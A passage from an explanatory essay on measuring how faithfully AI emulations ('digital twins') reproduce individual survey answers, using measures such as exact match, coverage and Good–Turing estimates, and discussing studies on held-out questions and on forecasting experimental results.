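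Two studies found something like the lookup table. Ahn and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of the variation in people's deviations in those experiments, but only 0.7% in 40 others. GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning explained 1.5% and 1.8%, respectively. Hashimoto and colleagues tested a system that completed stories by copying the most relevant ending from its training data. Using only the crowdworkers' ratings, the classifier identified the source of 77% of the endings, compared with 93% for a neural model. When it also had information about how each system produced its endings, it identified the copied ones perfectly.

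Judges can disagree about real systems too. In the study by Guo and colleagues, strangers preferred one emulation to the volunteer's real replies, but the volunteer's friends preferred the real replies.

### The smallest set of measures

Exact match with a new answer and how often the emulation repeats itself can together distinguish all six emulations, but neither measure can do so alone. Reassigned sheets have the same exact-match score as town draws, and the lookup table has the same score as own draws. Four of the six emulations repeat themselves every time, so repetition alone cannot distinguish those four. Reliably distinguishing exact-match scores of 42% and 46% takes about 2,400 independent comparisons for each emulation.

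Together with the person's retest agreement, these measures also show how far the emulation is from the person's response distribution. If p is the person's probability for an answer and q the emulation's, then

Σ(p − q)² = Σp² + Σq² − 2Σpq

If answers are independent, Σp² is the person's retest agreement, Σq² is how often the emulation repeats its answer, and Σpq is exact match. Researchers can use these three rates to estimate the squared distance, averaged over people and questions, without knowing anyone's probabilities. This distance is 0.62 for the reassigned sheets, 0.54 for the lookup table, 0.46 for the most common answer, 0.26 for the most likely answer, 0.04 for town draws and zero for own draws.

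Park and colleagues' survey figures give 0.80 + 0.95 − 2 × 0.73 = 0.29 for Claude Opus 5.5 with interviews and survey answers, and 0.81 + 0.79 − 2 × 0.69 = 0.22 for the older GPT-4o with interviews alone. The comparison is rough because the question sets differed and the participants may have remembered some answers. Still, GPT-4o seems to have come closer to how people's answers vary, even though it matched fewer of them.

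The combined number shouldn't replace the separate measures. Town draws score 0.04 without using any information about individuals, and a low score doesn't guarantee the right relations between answers to different questions. A larger lookup table that stores many recorded answers from each person and picks one at random could score almost zero, but it would have no answers to pick from for a new question.

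## Measuring fidelity on new questions and unexpected answers

A lookup table of Ana's old answers has no answer to whether the library should start lending tools, because nobody has asked her that before. People mostly want emulations for new questions like this, since they can reuse her recorded answers to old ones. An emulation can also fail on a familiar question if Ana gives an answer that it never produces. For example, when asked what the town should build on an empty site, she might say a bat sanctuary.

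Most tests reveal little about either problem. Researchers usually withhold some of a person's recorded answers and have the emulation predict them, but the questions they test come from the same questionnaire as the others and often resemble them. If the questionnaire offers only a park, housing or a school, Ana can't ask for a bat sanctuary. Even when the format allows rare answers, they hardly affect the scores. An emulation that never gives an answer chosen by 1% of people loses at most one percentage point of exact match, and its total variation distance increases by about 0.01.

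### Held-out questions and held-out studies

An emulation's score can depend largely on how closely the withheld question resembles the recorded ones. Suppose an emulation just copies each person's deviation from the average on the most similar recorded question. If the stable parts of people's deviations on the two questions correlate at 0.8, and each answer has a reliability of 0.612, the figure from Twin-2K-500, the copied deviations will correlate with the actual deviations at 0.8 × 0.612 = 0.49. That gives a de-meaned R² of 24%, more than twice the highest figure that Ahn and colleagues report for an AI model in their main comparison. If the stable parts correlate at only 0.1, copying scores 0.4%. Researchers who withhold single questions should therefore compare the emulation with this kind of copying, just as they compare accuracy scores with the item-mean baseline.

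Withholding a whole study removes most of the near-duplicates. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, compared several ways of withholding data. They built the SocSci210 dataset from 2.9 million answers that 400,491 participants gave in 210 experiments, with a demographic description of each participant. They fine-tuned models on part of the data and used earth mover's distance to measure how closely the predicted distributions matched the human ones.

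Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B improved its match with people's answers by 26% on studies it had never seen. The improvement was 49% for new outcome questions within a known experiment, and 71% for new conditions when the model had trained on other conditions of the same experiment. New conditions are easier to predict because the model has already seen how people answered the same question after reading a slightly different text. Training on as little as a tenth of an experiment's data reduced the error for its other participants by 13%, but the small training set makes that figure hard to compare with the others.

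These results concern distributions of answers. Kolluri and colleagues consider matching distributions more important for experiments than predicting individual answers accurately, because experiments compare groups. They also point out that people with the same demographics can answer differently. Ahn and colleagues tested whether the same fine-tuned models could also tell individuals apart.

| Model | De-meaned R², 170 training studies | De-meaned R², 40 held-out studies |
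|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to reproduce people's answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Fine-tuned to prefer the right person's answer | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |

The model in the first row behaved rather like the lookup table, and it also predicted average answers less accurately on new studies. The correlation between its average prediction for each question and the average human answer fell from 0.91 on the training studies to 0.50 on the held-out ones.

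The 7.57% may include answers the model had memorised, so the drop may not be due only to new studies being harder. GPT-4o-mini is also a different model from the one Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned, so the table doesn't show how much fine-tuning changed that model. Demographics can't reveal much about anyone. GPT-4.1 reached only 2.19% with them in the mega-study, so a score near 2% on new studies may be about as high as a prompted model can get from demographics.

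A question can also be new to Ana's records but familiar to the language model, because the model's training data may include published polls on the subject. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) compared a system called THESEUS with real polls. THESEUS came within 2.1 points on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but it was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, the polling company that published these results, has a commercial interest in real respondents. The 12.8 points is also the largest error, so the contrast looks sharper than it would with an average. Still, accuracy on frequently polled questions is weak evidence of accuracy on questions that nobody has polled.

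### Missing information or unused information

In Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 13.4 points of person-by-item signal on ten questions about people's own policy views and 0.4 points on 29 others. The records may contain little that bears on the 29, which would call for different interviews, or the model may fail to use what they contain, which would call for a better model. Ahn and colleagues say their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

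Some results suggest that the models are missing information. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, varied the information models received before predicting people's answers to a personality questionnaire. The parts of a person's record most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as the full record, and occasionally better, while demographics alone did worse. Changing the model has helped less. In the mega-study, four other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had a de-meaned R² of 2.19% to 3.44%, below GPT-4.1's 4.44%.

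The ridge regression also did better on the Twin-2K-500 questions (15.4%) than on the mega-study's new experiments (9.0%), with the same kind of records and training for both. The records therefore seem to contain less information about how people would answer in the new experiments, unless people's answers in the experiments were noisier.

But 9.0% is still twice what GPT-4.1 achieved, so GPT-4.1 probably didn't use all the information it had. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Pew gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 extended profiles of the people who had answered a January 2026 survey, and had each model emulate them. The two models came within 5 points of the real results on partly different questions. If missing information were the only problem, they should have failed on mostly the same questions. However, these were errors in the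 totals, and an error of 4.9 points counts as a success while 5.1 counts as a failure, so chance could explain some of the difference.

Zhang and Ma also tested whether models use information about when a survey took place. They had the models emulate people who had answered repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and told the models the date or described current events. The models usually recognised the date and the events, but their accuracy barely changed. For DeepSeek V4-Flash, it stayed between 76.5% and 77.0%. The models may have failed to work out how the events would affect people, or the events may have made little difference to these answers.

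A fairer comparison would put other participants' answers to the new question into the model's prompt, so that the model and the regression had the same information. Scoring the regression separately on the policy questions and the other 29 would also help. If it did well on the 29, the records contain information that the language model failed to use, but if it recovered almost nothing, the records probably lack that information.

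### No earlier answer to compare with

As Ahn and colleagues note, a question that a person has never faced has no earlier answer to serve as a benchmark. The researcher has to collect both the person's first answer and the retest after the emulation has made its prediction. To keep the test fair, someone other than the developer should write the questions, after the developer has frozen the emulation.

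Even then, the retest may be a misleading benchmark, because Ana may form her opinion while answering. Suppose she has no view about lending tools and is equally likely to say yes or no, depending on what comes to mind. Once she has answered, she adopts that answer as her view and repeats it nine times out of ten when asked again. Her retest agreement is 90%, but nobody could have predicted her first answer more than half the time. A perfect emulation would score 50%. Dividing that by her retest agreement gives 56%, so the emulation would look mediocre.

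A retest can also make Ana seem less predictable than she is once her view has settled. She may answer hastily at first, think about it on the way home, and change her mind, so her first two answers would often disagree. Asking a third time would reveal this, because her second and third answers would agree more often than her first and second. The researcher would also have to decide whether the emulation should predict her first reaction or her settled view. Someone testing an advertisement probably wants the first reaction, while someone building an assistant to make decisions for her probably wants the settled view.

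Asking Ana a third time won't reveal whether she made up her opinion on the spot and then stuck to it, since she would answer just as consistently if her opinion were old and firm. An experiment can help, in which researchers mention the cost of the tools to a random half of the participants before the first asking, and mention neighbours who can't afford their own tools to the other half. If the two halves give very different answers, as they did in the Cold War experiment about communist reporters, many people were probably working out their answers during the interview.

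### Answers that the emulation never gives

To measure how well an emulation handles unexpected answers, researchers first have to let people answer in their own words and then group answers that mean the same thing. Coverage is the share of people's answers that the emulation ever produces:

coverage = sum of p(a) over every answer a that the emulation gives

where p(a) is the share of people who give answer a. Suppose a hundred residents say what they would build on the empty site, and an emulation of the town answers the same question a thousand times.

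| Answer | Residents | Emulation ever gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 40 | Yes |
| Housing | 25 | Yes |
| School | 12 | Yes |
| Market | 8 | Yes |
| Swimming pool | 5 | No |
| Ten other answers, one resident each | 10 | No |

The emulation gives only 4 of the 15 different answers, but its coverage is 40 + 25 + 12 + 8 = 85%, because most residents gave one of those four. A builder who wants to know what most people would accept needs the coverage figure, while a council looking for ideas would care more about the eleven missing answers.

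The residents' own list is also incomplete, since the next person might suggest something new. The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability of that:

probability of a new answer ≈ number of answers given exactly once / number of people asked

Here it is 10/100, or 10%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Turing with the idea. It works because each resident's answer can be compared with the other 99. Exactly ten residents gave an answer that nobody else gave, so a resident picked at random has a 10% chance of having an answer that is new compared with the other 99. The chance for a hundred-and-first resident should be nearly the same.

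An answer with probability p appears exactly once among n people with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all possible answers gives the expected number of answers that appear once. Dividing that number by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all possible answers, which is the probability that one person gives an answer that none of n − 1 others give.

The list from a hundred residents should therefore cover about 90% of future answers, only slightly more than the emulation's 85%. The remaining 10% is estimated from the ten answers given once and could easily be off by 6 points either way, so a study this small couldn't establish that the emulation does worse. The estimate also doesn't show what the new answers will be. It depends on how the researcher groups answers, because counting "playground" as a kind of park would leave fewer answers that appear only once.

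The same formula shows whether running the emulation more times would produce new answers. If every answer appears many times in a thousand runs, the estimated probability of a new one is zero, so another thousand runs would probably produce none.

An emulation can achieve high coverage just by giving enough different answers, including ones no person would give. Researchers should also check what share of its answers people actually give. The benchmark is again the Good–Turing estimate that about 10% of new residents' answers wouldn't be on the list of 15. So an emulation with 10% of its answers off the list is no more unusual than another group of residents, but one with 40% off the list probably is.

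An emulation of Ana alone needs a different design, since nobody can ask her the same question a hundred times. Researchers could ask her a hundred open questions once each, run the emulation fifty times on each question, and count the questions for which her answer appears among the emulation's fifty. If her answer is missing for 15 questions, a judge who knows every answer the emulation gives could use any one of those 15 answers to tell her from the emulation.

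### Evidence from open-ended and unusual answers

Word association is about as open as a question can be, since a participant sees a word and replies with whatever comes to mind. Zhang and Ma compared published human associations with those of three language models, using lists of words connected with personality, stereotypes and morality. The human data contained the widest range of words despite having fewer responses in total. This strengthens the result, because a larger set of responses would normally contain more different words.

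The human and model networks shared fewer than half of their words, and the models left out many that people used. Like the 4 out of 15 in the town, this figure counts rare and common words equally, so the models may still have covered most of what people said. Words also tended to cluster in some of the same groups in both networks. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and an older Claude Haiku, all small by current standards. The study compared whole populations, so it can't show whether a model would produce Ana's associations.

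People also left more of the words blank. Claude Haiku had the fewest missing responses but a narrow vocabulary. A faithful emulation should sometimes fail to think of a response, and researchers may overlook this if they delete blanks before comparing the other answers.

The same study found that models emulating Twin-2K-500 participants gave too narrow a range of answers even on simple tasks. In one task, participants saw a number meant to influence their guesses and were then asked how many African countries there are. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases, Gemma-4-31B in 99.3% and gpt-oss-120b in 93%. The models rarely produced the plausible wrong guesses needed to emulate someone who doesn't know the answer.

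Some answers that are common among people are rare among models. In a task where participants repeatedly guess which of two outcomes will come next, the best strategy is always to guess the likelier one. Every model chose that strategy, compared with 30% of people. If the models never chose anything else, their coverage was 30%, even though the closed format offered the other strategies. In a question about a vaccine with a small risk, the models refused the vaccine between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, while people typically refuse it about 45% of the time.

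Ahn and colleagues measured something similar on ordinary rating scales. Their measure, the effective number of answers, is the exponential of the entropy:

effective answers = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The effective number of options equals 4 if people use four options equally, and falls as their answers concentrate on fewer options. Ana's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give about 2.5, and the predictor that always predicts A gives 1. The median ratio of the emulations' effective number to people's was 0.49 in SocSci210, 0.57 in Twin-2K-500, 0.70 in the mega-study and 0.85 in the American election survey. On another 28 SocSci210 questions, the model gave everyone the same answer. If emulations neglect options when given the full list, they may well miss unlisted answers too, though these ratios can't establish that.

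A model can also use the whole range of answers and still get their distribution wrong. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) had 34 models rate the daily work engagement, creativity and trust of imaginary employees. Most of the models used enough of the scale to pass the test for range, but they generally failed to reproduce the distributions found in human research. The paper also describes recent work that aims to generate characters covering the full range of human traits, whether or not the proportions are right. Such characters could help a designer find unusual objections to a product, but not estimate how common those objections are.

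### Predicting the results of new experiments

Language models can predict some new results very well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans economists had registered before running their studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect. She used only results that appeared after the models' training data ended, and gave the models no internet access. This removes most of the advantage a model could get from having read the results, though Vivalt acknowledges that some results may have leaked into the training data.

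The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 20, that is an error of about 1 point instead of 1.6. Its mean squared error was 39% lower than that benchmark's, and 55% lower where Vivalt could subtract the sampling error in the published results. The models' forecast ranges also contained the true result about as often as they should. A few papers accounted for much of the squared error, so the model did better on a typical study than its mean squared error suggests.

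Older results point the same way. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the actual effect sizes was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts, 0.87 for those of 119 human experts, and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5's. *The AI interviewer* cites a model that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with about 78% accuracy.

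Models can also predict average answers to new questions. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a study by Monsa, Zohar and Arzy in which GPT-4 wrote personality questions and estimated the average answers before 600 people responded. The estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for questions based on a psychiatric manual and 0.85 for questions based on an astrology book. GPT-4 also predicted how answers to different questions would correlate, which is harder than predicting averages. The questions may have been unusually easy for GPT-4 because it wrote them.

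All these studies tested predictions about groups. Vivalt, Lippert and colleagues, and the field-experiment study tested predictions of the effects or outcomes of experiments, while Monsa and colleagues tested predictions of average answers and the relations between questions. Most of this is closest to what Ahn and colleagues call item-mean fidelity. If a treatment raises average support for the library from 50 to 55, a model can forecast the 5-point rise exactly without correctly predicting whether Ana's support rose, fell or stayed the same.

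Forecasting an effect is also different from producing it by emulating participants one at a time. Zhang and Ma checked whether six models reproduced 16 effects on judgement and choice that had appeared among the Twin-2K-500 participants. One model reproduced 11, and the others between 5 and 7. Many of these effects are in psychology textbooks, so they were probably in the models' training data, but the models often gave the rational answer when emulating a person. Interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, seem even harder to reproduce. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. This may be partly because interactions are often smaller and harder to detect in people too.

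Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a more direct test of individual fidelity, a September 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 simulated social media posts. The predictions matched 70.7% of reactions, but always predicting the most common reaction would have matched about 79.3%.

In a second test, the models predicted only whether people would like or dislike each post. The best were right about 67% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always predicted "like". But their predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the real reactions, so they identified some of the dislikes, which a constant guess can't do. If that correlation pooled all the posts, part of it could come from predicting which posts most people dislike. More detailed profiles barely improved accuracy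 in the first test, so what each person had said about their own attitudes and preferences probably helped the models little.
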